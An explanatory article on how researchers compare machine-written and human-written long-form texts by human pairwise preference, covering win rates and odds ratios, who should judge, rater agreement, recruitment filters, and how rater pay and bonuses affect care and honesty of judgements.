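# Comparing Long-Form Writing by Human Preference: Rater Pay, Written Rationales, Random Order and Citation Removal

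## What is a pairwise comparison of long-form writing?

In a pairwise comparison of long-form writing, a person reads two texts on the same subject and says which is better. Researchers use these comparisons mainly to find out how well language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write compared with people. One text therefore usually comes from a model and the other from a human author. "Long-form" covers anything from a few paragraphs upward, including encyclopedia articles, research summaries, legal memos and fiction. The person who chooses is the rater (papers also say annotator, judge, labeller or evaluator), and the existing text, usually human-written, is the reference article.

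*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 recent computational-linguistics papers in which people evaluated long machine-written texts. Of these, 22% used pairwise comparison. Yes-or-no judgements were slightly more common, at 26%, and many of the other papers used rating scales.

### How a study runs

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model writes encyclopedia articles as well as people do. It picks 100 topics before seeing any of the model's output, so that it can't keep only those the model happened to write about well.

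For each topic, the team needs a text that a model writes from a prompt and a reference article to compare it with. The team can use an existing article or commission one. In *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test of systems that summarise research, raters compared a system's report with the survey of earlier work that human authors had written for a published paper. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) paid writers from American creative-writing programmes $75 an excerpt to imitate a well-known author in up to 450 words, and gave three models the same brief. Commissioning costs more, but it gives the writer and the model the same assignment. An existing article had its own purpose, length and house rules, and those differences may affect which text raters prefer.

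The team then puts both texts in the same typeface and layout, removes anything that would reveal their sources, and shows them side by side on a screen. The removal is seldom perfect. Raters for *PaperOrchestra* (2026), a system that drafts scientific papers, saw two manuscripts side by side. Some manuscripts still had conference templates or authors' names, which raters were told to ignore.

Then the team recruits enough raters for three different people to judge each pair. Mei and colleagues found that three was the most common number of raters, with a median of 170 judged samples per study. Each rater reads both articles to the end and picks one.

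Comparing long articles takes a lot of reading. If each article is 1,500 words long, a rater reads 3,000 words per judgement, and a study with 300 judgements requires 900,000 words of reading. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts read and ranked three research reports at a time, and each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared documents, slides and spreadsheets from their own occupations, and each comparison took over an hour.

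### From choices to a win rate, and from a win rate to odds

One hundred pairs with three raters each make 300 judgements. Suppose 174 of them go to the model. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the model's text, so here it is 174 divided by 300, or 58%. If raters had no preference either way, it would sit near 50%. (How many judgements are enough, and how to count ties where raters may declare them, are separate problems.)

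The same 58% can come from very different voting patterns. The three raters might agree on every topic, with the model winning 58 topics and losing 42, which gives it 174 of the 300 votes. Or they might split two to one on every topic, with the model taking the majority on 74 and the human author on 26, which also gives the model 174 votes. In the first case, the model's articles are plainly better on some topics and plainly worse on others, whereas in the second nearly every comparison is close.

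Many papers report odds instead of a win rate. The odds are the votes for the model's text divided by the votes for the human reference article, which here gives 174 / 126 = 1.38. Odds of 1 mean no preference, and odds below 1 favour the human article. The win rate equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, or 1.38 / 2.38 = 0.58.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report an "odds ratio" that is easy to confuse with the odds above. They divide the odds that readers pick the model's excerpt by the odds that they pick the human one. When ties are impossible, the second figure is the reciprocal of the first, so their ratio is the square of the odds above. Their results match this, with an odds ratio of 1.87 and a predicted win rate of 58% in one condition, and 5.42 and 70% in another.

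| Win rate of the model's text | Odds | Odds ratio as Chakrabarty and colleagues compute it |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 54% | 1.17 | 1.38 |
| 58% | 1.38 | 1.91 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 5.44 |
| 80% | 4.00 | 16.00 |

The 54% row matches a real result. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz in *The New York Times* in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. Squaring those odds gives 1.38, the same as the plain odds in the invented study, although the preference is half the size. Odds ratios of 5 and 16 correspond to win rates of 69% and 80%, which are large but less overwhelming than the ratios sound, since the human author still gets 31% and 20% of the votes.

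### Why people judge, and why they judge two texts at once

A program can mark a multiple-choice test against an answer key, but long-form writing has no single correct answer. Two good articles on the Suez Canal may have almost no sentences in common, so a program that scored a model's article by its overlap with a reference article would give a low score to a good article that was written differently. Mei and colleagues say that automated metrics work poorly on long-form writing and that researchers still treat human evaluation as the gold standard.

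About half of the papers Hwang and colleagues read used models as judges. But, as they describe, researchers usually check a model judge against human choices, very often pairwise ones. In 2025, the automated grader that Patwardhan and colleagues built agreed with human experts in 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another in only 71%. A better reason for using human judges is that when the question is which text readers prefer, readers' choices are direct evidence that a model can only predict.

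If raters score each article instead of comparing them, the average can hide what most raters prefer. Suppose the three raters in the invented study marked articles out of 100. On one topic, the first rater gives the human-written reference article 80 and the model's article 40. The other two, who use only a narrow band of the scale, both give the reference 65 and the model's article 70. The reference article wins on average, 70 to 60, although two of the three raters preferred the model's. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) extends a proof from economics to show that giving everyone the same scale does not solve this problem. Raters would also have to agree on what the best and worst possible texts look like. A correct and an incorrect version can perhaps set those endpoints in translation, but nothing can set them for an open-ended article.

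In a pairwise comparison, each rater casts one vote per pair and doesn't have to decide what a score of 70 means. Comparing also seems easier for people than scoring. The psychologist Thurstone observed in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they put a value on one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same among lawyers who either compared legal work or scored it against a list of criteria, though a preference for longer texts may explain part of the difference. An older experiment by Belz and Kow (2010), which the *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) summarises, used machine-written weather reports and short phrases that pick out an object. Preference judgements separated the systems more sharply than a rating scale did, and varied less from person to person.

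In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, the experts' rankings scored 0.795 when they compared paintings and 0.697 when they rated them. It is not known whether the gap is the same size for a 2,000-word article, which no one can take in at a glance.

A pairwise comparison shows which of two works raters prefer, but not how good either one is. With the paintings, only the ratings placed the works on a scale from poor to excellent. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, warns that a "poor" item will regularly beat a "very poor" one without being any good. So how informative the 58% is depends on how strong the reference articles are. One vote per pair also discards how strongly each rater felt. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky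 point out that a system can win more than half its pairs and still be the worse choice if it fails catastrophically in the rest.

### Writing quality, accuracy and usefulness

"Which is better?" is an ambiguous question because an article can be good in some ways and bad in others. It can be enjoyable to read but wrong about dates, accurate but so badly organized that the reader gives up, or accurate and well written but no help to the person who needed it.

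Writing quality here means how clear and fluent a text's sentences are, how sensibly its parts are ordered, and how well its style suits the subject. Factual accuracy is whether its statements are true, and usefulness is what a reader can learn from it or do with it. Evaluators often assess these qualities separately. *WIKIGENBENCH* (2024), a test of machine-written Wikipedia articles, has separate measures for writing, informativeness and verifiability. In *DeepScholar-Bench*, raters compared a system's report with the human section on organisation and coherence only, and the researchers assessed coverage of facts and choice of references in separate tasks.

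Models differ in which of these qualities they are best at. When Patwardhan and colleagues compared 2025 models with human professionals, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for the look of its documents and GPT-5 for following instructions and calculating correctly. An overall preference combines such strengths into a single judgment, and nobody can recover them from it. Usefulness is even harder to infer from general quality. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) measured what people learned from science news and compared it with scores from automatic metrics and model judges. Every confidence interval for the correlation included zero, so the two may be modestly related, but neither can be used as a substitute for the other.

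What raters should see depends on what they are judging. To judge accuracy, they need the citations, access to the sources and time to check them. They need none of this to judge prose, and the citations may distract them. Chakrabarty and colleagues, for example, showed readers only the two excerpts when asking which was better written overall, but added a passage by a given author when asking which was closer to that author's style. The team in the invented study asks only about writing quality, so it can remove the references from both articles without depriving raters of anything they need. The drawback is that a fluent article full of invented facts could legitimately win.

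Style and content can't be cleanly separated. A rater who knows that a date is wrong will probably think less of the whole article, regardless of the instructions, and a paragraph may be vague because it is badly written or because the writer had nothing to report. Still, if raters aren't told what to judge, each has to decide for themselves.

### What else could produce 58%

The team wants to conclude that readers find the model's articles slightly better written. Several other factors could have produced the same 174 votes or hidden a different result, and each has a control meant to address it.

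- Raters may have clicked without reading. If 100 of the 300 judgements were coin flips that split evenly, the people who did read chose the model 124 times in 200, and the true figure is 62%. Better pay is meant to make care worth a rater's while, and a compulsory rationale, a written reason for each choice, is meant to make carelessness visible.
- Raters may favour a position on the page. If they pick the left-hand text 58% of the time whatever it contains, and the model's text is always on the left, the result is 58% with no preference for the model at all. Randomising the order is meant to spread that advantage over both texts.
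- Citations may impress. A page dense with footnotes can look authoritative to someone who never opens one; citation removal, which deletes markers, links and reference lists from both texts, is meant to take the impression away.
- Raters may recognise the machine and vote for or against it on principle. Frequent ChatGPT users are good at this, according to *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025). Blinding, which means keeping raters from knowing which text came from which source, is the intended remedy.
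- The longer text may simply seem more thorough. Instructions can address this, as in *PaperOrchestra*, where raters were not to decide on length alone, and so can matching the two texts for length.
- Finally, the raters may have been the wrong people to ask. A casual reader and a professional editor can both read with care and still want different things from an article. Rules about whom to recruit are meant to ensure that the 58% reflects the taste of the readers the study is about.

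## Who should judge: crowd workers, general readers or trained writers?

The choice of raters can reverse a study's result. Chakrabarty and colleagues showed the same pairs of excerpts to trained writers and to general readers with college degrees, and asked which excerpt was better written. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained writers chose the human excerpt 73% of the time, while the general readers chose the model's 57% of the time.

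### The same excerpts, two groups of readers

The trained writers were 28 students from American master's programmes in creative writing, including the Iowa Writers' Workshop. The 516 general readers came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers told nobody which excerpt came from a model, and they did not allow ties.

The first experiment covered 50 well-known authors. For every author, three of the trained writers each wrote an imitation, for a total of 150 excerpts. Each excerpt was paired with one from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. The writers and models worked from the same brief, which contained twenty passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the new excerpt.

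For the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Each version produced one excerpt, and GPT-4o then corrected the excerpt's grammar and any inconsistencies. The researchers paired each excerpt with all three human imitations of the same author, which made 90 more pairs.

Three trained writers judged each pair, along with 19 general readers in the first experiment and 21 in the second. They judged writing quality and closeness to the author's style in separate tasks. The trained writers made 1,440 of the 10,920 judgements, or about 51 each, and the general readers made the other 9,480, or about 18 each.

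| Judgements of writing quality | Odds ratio | Win rate of the model's text | Agreement (kappa) | How often two readers chose the same excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, prompted models | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 77% |
| General readers, prompted models | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 | 55% |
| Trained writers, fine-tuned models | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 84% |
| General readers, fine-tuned models | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 | 63% |

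The last column follows from the win rate and kappa, which measures how much more often raters agree than they would by chance. In the bottom row, two readers who each independently chose the model's excerpt 70% of the time would agree on 58% of pairs by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The actual readers agreed on about 63%. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, or (63 − 58) / (100 − 58) = 0.12.

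Fine-tuning moved both groups towards the model, and it moved the trained writers across the line. The same happened when readers judged style. With prompted models the odds ratio for style was 0.16 among trained writers and 1.06 among general readers, which is statistically indistinguishable from no preference. With fine-tuned models it was 8.16 and 16.65. Kappa for the style of fine-tuned text was 0.54 among trained writers and 0.26 among general readers. (These figures are easy to swap with those for quality, because the paper lists style first for prompted text and quality first for fine-tuned text.)

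The groups also ranked the models differently. General readers rated GPT-4o and Claude about equally, choosing their prompted excerpts over the human ones 62% and 60% of the time. Trained writers chose Claude's excerpts 43% of the time and GPT-4o's only 19%. A company could therefore release a different model depending on which group judged its tests. These models are now old, so the split is better evidence about readers than about current models' abilities.

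The trained writers who judged the excerpts had also written all the human ones. None of them judged their own work, but people who have been through similar workshops may share ideas about good prose, and those ideas would have shaped both the human excerpts and the judgments of them. This could have inflated the trained writers' agreement and their preference for human text in the first experiment. It is less likely to explain the second, in which they preferred the model's text to their colleagues'. A third group with the same training, who had written none of the excerpts, would show how much it mattered that the judges were also the writers.

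An earlier version of the paper had 131 general readers, and their odds ratio for the quality of fine-tuned text was 2.42 (95% CI 1.64 to 3.57), close enough to the trained writers' 1.87 that the two groups seemed to have converged. With 516 general readers, the ratio rose to 5.42 (95% CI 4.41 to 6.66), and the gap between the groups was clear. The confidence intervals for the two general-reader estimates do not overlap, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the rise. "General readers on Prolific" is a loose description of a population, and the later recruits, or the conditions in which they read, may have differed from the first.

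### Noise or taste?

Two general readers who judged the quality of the same prompted pair agreed 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The disagreement may be noise from many readers who were skimming, guessing or unable to tell the excerpts apart. It may instead reflect taste, with each reader having a firm, repeatable preference that others did not share, as people do about novels. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected less agreement among general readers because their tastes differ.

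Noise in the ratings is a defect that better recruitment or more careful reading should reduce. But differences of taste among raters are part of the finding, and a researcher who filters them out removes some of the readers the study was meant to describe.

Random clicking can't explain why the two groups disagreed. If general readers had the same taste as the trained writers but half of them clicked at random, the model's win rate would be about 39%, halfway between the trained writers' 27% and 50%. More random clicking would bring it closer to 50%, but never past it. The general readers' actual figure was 57%, and its confidence interval excludes 50%. On average, then, they were responding to something they liked in the model's text.

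It is less certain what they liked. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that general readers paid more attention to surface features such as grammar, clarity and flow. If so, the 57% could reflect a real preference, haste, or both, because someone who skims may also reliably pick the excerpt with smoother sentences.

Kappa can also be low when readers share a strong preference, because it measures whether they agree about *which* pairs the model wins. If every reader had a 70% chance of choosing the model on every pair, kappa would be zero. The trained writers largely agreed on which pairs the model won, even on fine-tuned text, where their overall preference was mild (58%). This resembles the first voting pattern in the invented encyclopedia study, in which the raters agreed on every topic and the model won some topics and lost others.

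Several kinds of evidence would help to separate noise from taste:

- The same reader could judge the same pair again some weeks later, with the excerpts in the opposite positions. A reader with a settled taste should mostly repeat the choice, and a guesser will repeat it half the time.
- A reader's choices on some pairs should predict their choices on others. If a reader keeps choosing plain prose over ornate prose, that is taste, however few people share it. Eighteen judgements per reader is thin material for this, and those eighteen may be split between two questions.
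- A few pairs could have a known answer, such as an excerpt beside a copy of itself with the sentences shuffled. Readers with unusual tastes should pass, and readers who aren't reading should often fail.
- To test for haste, the researchers could make half the readers wait a few minutes before choosing. If their preference for the model shrank, skimming had produced part of it.

### Earlier doubts about crowd workers

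Researchers worried about who should judge machine writing before models wrote well. Most early studies used Amazon's Mechanical Turk to recruit crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers on machine-written stories, poems and similar texts. The vast majority left out crucial details of how they had used these workers, so nobody could properly repeat the evaluations.

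They then had both Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers rate stories. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, only experts such as the teachers could distinguish human stories from those of the models of the time. The teachers did not find it easy, and in interviews described particular difficulties with rating the models' text.

One finding supports pairwise comparison. The workers' judgements improved when they saw a model's story alongside a human one, because the human story helped them calibrate their ratings. Some of the crowd's apparent incompetence may therefore have come from having to score a text with nothing to compare it to.

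Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, looked at what untrained raters pay attention to. They asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers to read five passages each, either stories, news articles or recipes, and say whether a person or a machine had written each one. Workers who saw text from GPT-2, a model released in 2019, were right 57.9% of the time. With its successor, GPT-3, they were right 49.9% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Agreement between workers was also close to zero.

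The researchers then labelled 150 of the explanations given by workers in the GPT-3 groups. Of the labels, 47% concerned form (such as spelling, grammar and tone) and 25% concerned what the text meant. GPT-3 could already write fluently, and its mistakes were often in the content, so form was a poor guide to whether a machine had written the text. Workers also disagreed about whether a spelling mistake pointed to a person or a machine.

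Brief training didn't help much. Clark and colleagues tried written advice, practice examples with answers, and practice on pairs of human and machine text. Accuracy rose to 55% at best. Only the practice examples with answers improved accuracy significantly overall, and they did not do so for any single type of text. Long experience seems to work better, since by 2025 frequent ChatGPT users were good at recognising its writing.

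This is indirect evidence about preference. Recognising a machine is a different task from choosing the better text, and each passage ended with the sentence that took it past 100 words, so the workers never had to follow a long argument. But the habit of judging by form matters for long articles too, because their deeper problems, such as repetition or a conclusion that does not follow, are visible only to a reader who remembers the earlier pages. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports that, in work on summaries, crowd workers had great difficulty assessing usefulness and whether a text repeats itself. The researchers behind that work recommended experts for those two qualities and thought crowd workers suitable for others.

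Experts are scarce, so studies that rely on them tend to have few evaluators. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites an older sample of papers in which 39% used between one and five evaluators of any kind. With so few, one person's dislike of long sentences can change the result.

### How reliable can a crowd be?

More recently, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) used a better-screened crowd and pairwise comparisons throughout in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant documents and then writes an answer from them. For each of 65 topics, they collected three answers by hired freelancers and three by GPT-4o, most of them around 250 words long. They recruited 420 raters on Prolific, five of whom compared each pair on seven questions, including which answer was easier to follow, which looked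 at more aspects of the topic and which was better overall.

The raters' initial agreement on overall quality was just 0.17 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.39 when the researchers removed the least competent raters, about a quarter of the total. It reached 0.47 when they also excluded 290 of the 1,352 pairs because they judged the answers too similar to separate. They concluded that a crowd can be reliable if researchers control for competence.

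That conclusion is probably right for some of the questions, but both corrections were partly bound to succeed. The researchers estimated competence with a statistical method called MACE, which uses only the raters' answers and no outside standard of correctness. It tends to give low scores to people who often depart from the consensus, so removing them raises agreement whether they were careless or had a minority taste. A frequent dissenter has probably misread something when the question is which answer covers more aspects of a topic, but this is much less clear when the question is which answer is better overall.

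The researchers also used disagreement to identify the "too similar" pairs, which were those where the five raters reached no majority on most of the questions. But this time three of the researchers checked the result by judging 30 of these pairs themselves. Their agreement on overall quality was 0.08, barely above chance, so the pairs do seem to have been hard to separate, and expertise didn't help much. Experts were more willing to call a pair a draw where the questions allowed it, whereas crowd raters tended to pick a side.

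A study of writing quality should not expect agreement as high as the best of these figures. Before any corrections, raters agreed most about how broadly and deeply an answer covered its topic (0.28 for each) and least about which answer had the more consistent style (0.11). Some of the disagreement may also have come from haste. The average rater took 25 minutes to judge 15 pairs, or 100 seconds per pair. In that time they had to read about 540 words and answer seven questions, which means reading more than 320 words a minute even if answering took no time.

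### What recruitment filters do

Nearly every study screens its crowd workers before it begins. Screening is meant to improve the judgements, but it also changes whose preferences the win rate measures.

The most common filter is the approval rate, the share of a worker's earlier tasks that were accepted. Clark and colleagues asked for more than 95% and over 1,000 completed tasks, Gienapp and colleagues for more than 99% and at least 500 tasks, and Chakrabarty and colleagues for 100%. A minimum number of tasks is useful because new workers can easily have a perfect record. This filter excludes people with a history of rejected work, but it still lets through a lot of poor work. Clark and colleagues had to discard 445 participants, 18.6% of the total, for explanations that were copied, vague or inconsistent with their answers. The filter also selects practised participants, who are not typical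 magazine readers and may have learned to read no more closely than a task requires.

Filters for language and country are easier to justify when raters are judging prose. Gienapp and colleagues required English as a first language and residence in a country where English is an official language. Chakrabarty and colleagues accepted only native-born residents of the United States and Britain. Such raters will probably notice unidiomatic phrases. But many people read English as a second language, and they may value short sentences and common words more than native speakers do. Excluding them leaves out a large part of the audience for an online encyclopedia read worldwide, though it hardly matters for a literary magazine in New York.

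Chakrabarty and colleagues also required a college degree, to ensure basic literacy, and they describe the resulting group as generally representative of people who buy books. That description is generous, because a degree doesn't show that someone reads literary fiction, and graduates who do paid studies and have never had a task rejected are a narrow subset of graduates. A team that wants book buyers' opinions could ask candidates which books they have bought lately.

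The most demanding filter is a qualification test, which candidates must pass before they see the real material. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) counted how many people pass one. They began with 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, all with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. After some training, the workers assessed three summaries on six points, such as grammar and faithfulness to the original document. The last document came with a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, to catch anyone who wasn't reading.

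Sixty-two workers failed to follow the highlighted instruction. Only 26 passed the whole test, eight with no mistakes and 18 with one. Those 26 could go on to about an hour of further rating, which 19 started and 12 finished. The process therefore lost 94% of candidates with excellent records, because they failed, declined or gave up.

The 12 workers who passed the screening were far more consistent than unscreened workers. On a later task, raters judged how much information two summaries had in common. Eight of the 12 completed all the work, and their agreement was 0.53, compared with 0.08 among 276 workers who had met only the basic requirements. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the unscreened workers who had spent long enough to read the texts and had completed at least three tasks, agreement barely changed.

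Screened workers can agree with each other and still be wrong, because people who passed the same test may have learned to apply the same mistaken rule. The researchers compared the screened workers' scores with expert judgements on 50 questions and found a correlation of 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. That interval is too wide to show how accurate the workers were.

Qualification tests can also bias a study of preference. Zhang and colleagues marked candidates against the researchers' own answers, which is reasonable for a question such as whether a summary contains a claim missing from the original. But if a team asked candidates which of two articles was better written and admitted only those who gave the "right" answer, it would recruit people who shared its taste. Agreement would rise, and the win rate would partly reflect how the raters were chosen. A safer test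 asks only questions that have a correct answer, such as what an article's third section was about.

For the invented encyclopedia study, that suggests general readers screened for attention and comprehension, including some who read English as a second language. To learn whether the articles also meet a professional standard, the team can add a group of editors, but it should report their votes separately. Chakrabarty and colleagues' results for individual authors show how the larger group can outweigh the smaller one when votes are combined. With both groups combined, readers preferred the fine-tuned model's writing for 28 of the 30 authors. But each author's score rests on 72 judgements, 63 from general readers and nine from trained writers, so the model could still have won comfortably even if all nine votes from trained writers had gone to the human excerpts.

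## What does paying raters more, or differently, change?

Pay has a level, which is how much a rater earns per hour, and a form, which is how that pay is calculated. The form can be an hourly wage, a piece rate (a fixed payment for each completed comparison), a bonus for accurate answers or for agreeing with other raters, or no pay. A figure such as "$15 an hour" gives only the level, so two studies with the same figure can reward quite different behaviour.

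### What each form rewards

If a team pays $7.50 for each pair of long articles, a rater who spends half an hour on a pair earns $15 an hour. A rater who skims both articles in ten minutes earns $45 an hour, and one who reads only the opening paragraphs and votes after two minutes earns $225. Each submits one vote, which doesn't show whether they read to the end. Doubling the piece rate doubles all three wages, so the gap between the most and least careful raters grows from $210 to $420 an hour.

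Paying raters by the hour removes the reward for speed, but it also lets them earn money without working. An accuracy bonus rewards neither, but it requires a question with a right answer, and there is no right answer to which article is better written.

Using agreement as a substitute, by paying a bonus to raters who side with the majority, can reward them for misreporting their preferences. Suppose 58% of raters honestly prefer the model's article on a topic. A rater in the other 42% who suspects that the model's article is the popular one now earns more by voting for it. If everyone guesses the majority correctly and votes to earn the bonus, the model gets 100% of the votes, although nobody's opinion has changed. The raters would also agree perfectly, so the study would look more reliable than an honest one. If they guess wrongly, perhaps because they assume that other people dislike machine-written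 prose, the vote shifts toward the other article. To guess, they need a cue that they expect others to notice, such as length or polish, so the bonus gives surface features extra weight.

### A fair price for one pair

Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants in *How many words do we read per minute?* and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. At the non-fiction rate, two 3,000-word encyclopedia articles take about 25 minutes to read (6,000 / 238). With five more minutes to choose one and write down a reason, each pair takes half an hour and costs $7.50 at $15 an hour. The five minutes are a guess and should be replaced with the time a few raters take in a pilot.

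We can use the same method to estimate the cost of the invented encyclopedia study from earlier, whose articles were 1,500 words long. Each judgement takes just under 18 minutes and costs $4.40, so 300 judgements cost $1,320 before the platform's fees.

A price per pair that is fair on average still underpays slow readers. According to Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?*, most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute. At $7.50 for the pair of 3,000-word articles, a rater at the top of that range earns $18 an hour and one at the bottom earns about $11.50. The slower readers may include many of the second-language readers whom the encyclopedia study needs. Paying $10 a pair would raise the pay of a rater who reads 175 words a minute to about $15 an hour.

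### What studies have paid

Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their trained writers $75 for ten comparisons of writing quality, or $7.50 a pair. That matches the price above, but their excerpts were at most 450 words. Reading a pair of 450-word fiction excerpts takes about three and a half minutes, so with the same five-minute allowance the writers earned around $53 an hour. They received $100 for ten comparisons of style, because they also had to read a passage by the original author. The general readers received about $15 an hour, or roughly $2 a pair at the same pace.

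Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, also paid $7.50 per comparison. They had a model assemble stories, which they called Frankentexts, mostly from fragments of human-written books. Three Upwork freelancers each received $150 to compare 20 Frankentexts with ordinary model-written stories on plot, creativity, development, language use and overall interest. The target length was about 500 words per story. A freelancer who took ten minutes per pair would have earned $45 an hour, and one who took half an hour would have earned $15.

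Gienapp and colleagues paid their crowd raters far less per pair. Each rater received $5.50 for a questionnaire of 15 pairs, or 37 cents a pair. The average questionnaire took 25 minutes, which gives the reported wage of $13.20 an hour. Their summary of key figures also lists 0.6 minutes per judgement, which can't be right if a judgement is one answer to one question. With seven questions on each of 15 pairs, a questionnaire had 105 answers. At 0.6 minutes each, they would take 63 minutes, and the wage would be $5.24 an hour. Dividing the 25 minutes by 105 gives 14 seconds an answer, which fits the stated wage.

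Payments to raters alone come to 5.2 cents per answer. The whole budget of $3,672.54, which includes pilot studies and fees, comes to 7.8 cents for each of the 47,320 answers. The researchers put the cost at 6 cents. Five raters answered each question, so one combined answer cost about 30 cents at that rate.

| Raters | Words in a pair | Pay per pair | Pay per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example above | 6,000 | $7.50 | $1.25 |
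| Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers judging quality | up to 900 | $7.50 | at least $8.33 |
| Pham and colleagues, freelancers | about 1,000 | $7.50 | about $7.50 |
| Gienapp and colleagues, crowd raters | about 540 | $0.37 | about $0.68 |

Even the $13.20 is less generous than it looks, because it assumes that raters read more than 320 words a minute, as calculated earlier. Brysbaert, quoted by the British Psychological Society, calls even 300 unrealistic for most people. At the average speed, reading the 15 pairs would take 34 minutes, and the wage would be $9.70 an hour with no time allowed for the questions. Under a piece rate, skimming therefore makes a study's hourly pay look higher.

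Researchers can also misjudge in advance how long a task will take. In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) paid raters $1.20 a task, which they called roughly $18 an hour based on their own estimate of how long a task took. These figures imply that a rater had four minutes to read a news article or a dialogue and choose between summaries of it in five pairs. Someone reading at 238 words a minute gets through about 950 words in four minutes, which leaves no time to choose. If a task took eight minutes, the wage was $9 an hour.

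### Does more money produce better work?

The main experiments on rater pay date from 2009 to 2015, used Mechanical Turk, and mostly concerned tasks with right answers. In 2009 Mason and Watts found in two experiments that higher pay made people do more work but not better work. They attributed this to anchoring, the tendency to judge a value by the first figure one sees. Workers who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no greater need to try hard.

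The form of pay did matter. A quota, which pays for finishing a set amount, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. In a rating study, the closest thing to a quota is a single payment for a fixed batch of pairs, like the batches of ten that Chakrabarty and colleagues gave their trained writers. Raters can't earn more by rushing through a batch, although they can still finish sooner.

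Shaw, Horton and Chen compared fourteen incentive schemes in 2011 and saw little difference in quality. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, point out that the bonuses were only 3 cents on top of a base payment of 30 cents. Of the four schemes that tied pay to performance, only the one that penalised workers whose answers disagreed with other people's differed significantly from ordinary payment. So workers do respond to pressure to agree, which is useful when agreement tends to mean that people have found the right answer, but harmful when the question is one of taste.

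Ho and colleagues then ran larger experiments of their own. In the first, 1,000 workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words into which the researchers had inserted 20 spelling mistakes. All the workers accepted the job for 50 cents. Some then learned that they would get an extra dollar whatever they did, and others that they would get it if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. This timing meant the extra money could not affect who took the job, so any difference had to come from what people did once they had started.

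Workers in each of the two extra-dollar groups found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers who received only the 50 cents. The conditional bonus was cheaper, with an average total payment of $0.97 instead of $1.50.

Ho and colleagues suggest that an unconditional dollar makes workers read more carefully because they always suspect that a researcher will reject poor work and refuse to pay, so a larger payment gives them more to lose. To test this, they told half the workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee the base payment. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. Gratitude seems a less likely explanation, because a surprise dollar worked no better than the same dollar advertised in advance in a second experiment, where 800 workers looked for differences between pairs of images. Both improved accuracy, and a bonus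 for getting 80% of the pairs right improved it more.

The size of a bonus matters up to a point. In a further proofreading experiment with 451 workers, a bonus of 5 cents did little or nothing, while workers found 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar. This may explain why Shaw and colleagues found no effect. It may also explain why *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of a bonus alone changed neither quality nor effort, since every worker had a bonus and the smallest was already four times the base payment. In that study, effort did rise when the bonus went up between tasks, and fell when it went down, so a team that runs short of money halfway through should probably collect fewer judgements instead of cutting the rate.

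Bonuses made no clear difference to the quality of work on two other tasks. When 220 workers copied out handwriting, those on ordinary pay already got 95.2% of the words right, so there was little room to improve. When 400 workers transcribed recordings of people with heavy accents, ordinary pay produced 75.4% accuracy and bonuses did not raise it. Workers who spent longer on these tasks did not do better, whereas each extra minute of proofreading was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses improve work when extra effort improves it, and they recommend running a small pilot and plotting time against quality before offering a bonus.

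### From spelling mistakes to taste

Like proofreading, judging two long articles requires close attention to several hundred words or more, so better pay will probably get raters to read more of the text. It is much less clear how that will affect their votes. A rater who reaches the end of an article may find that it contradicts itself, or may come to appreciate its slow opening. Once raters have read both articles, higher pay won't make their tastes agree, just as it didn't help workers understand an accent.

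Chakrabarty and colleagues' results can't separate the effect of pay from the effect of training. Their trained writers earned more than the general readers and agreed with one another far more, but they also had years of training in common. A cleaner test would randomly divide one group of raters in half, pay one half $7.50 a pair and the other $15, and compare how well each half remembers the articles, how often they make the same choices when asked again later, and which texts they prefer.

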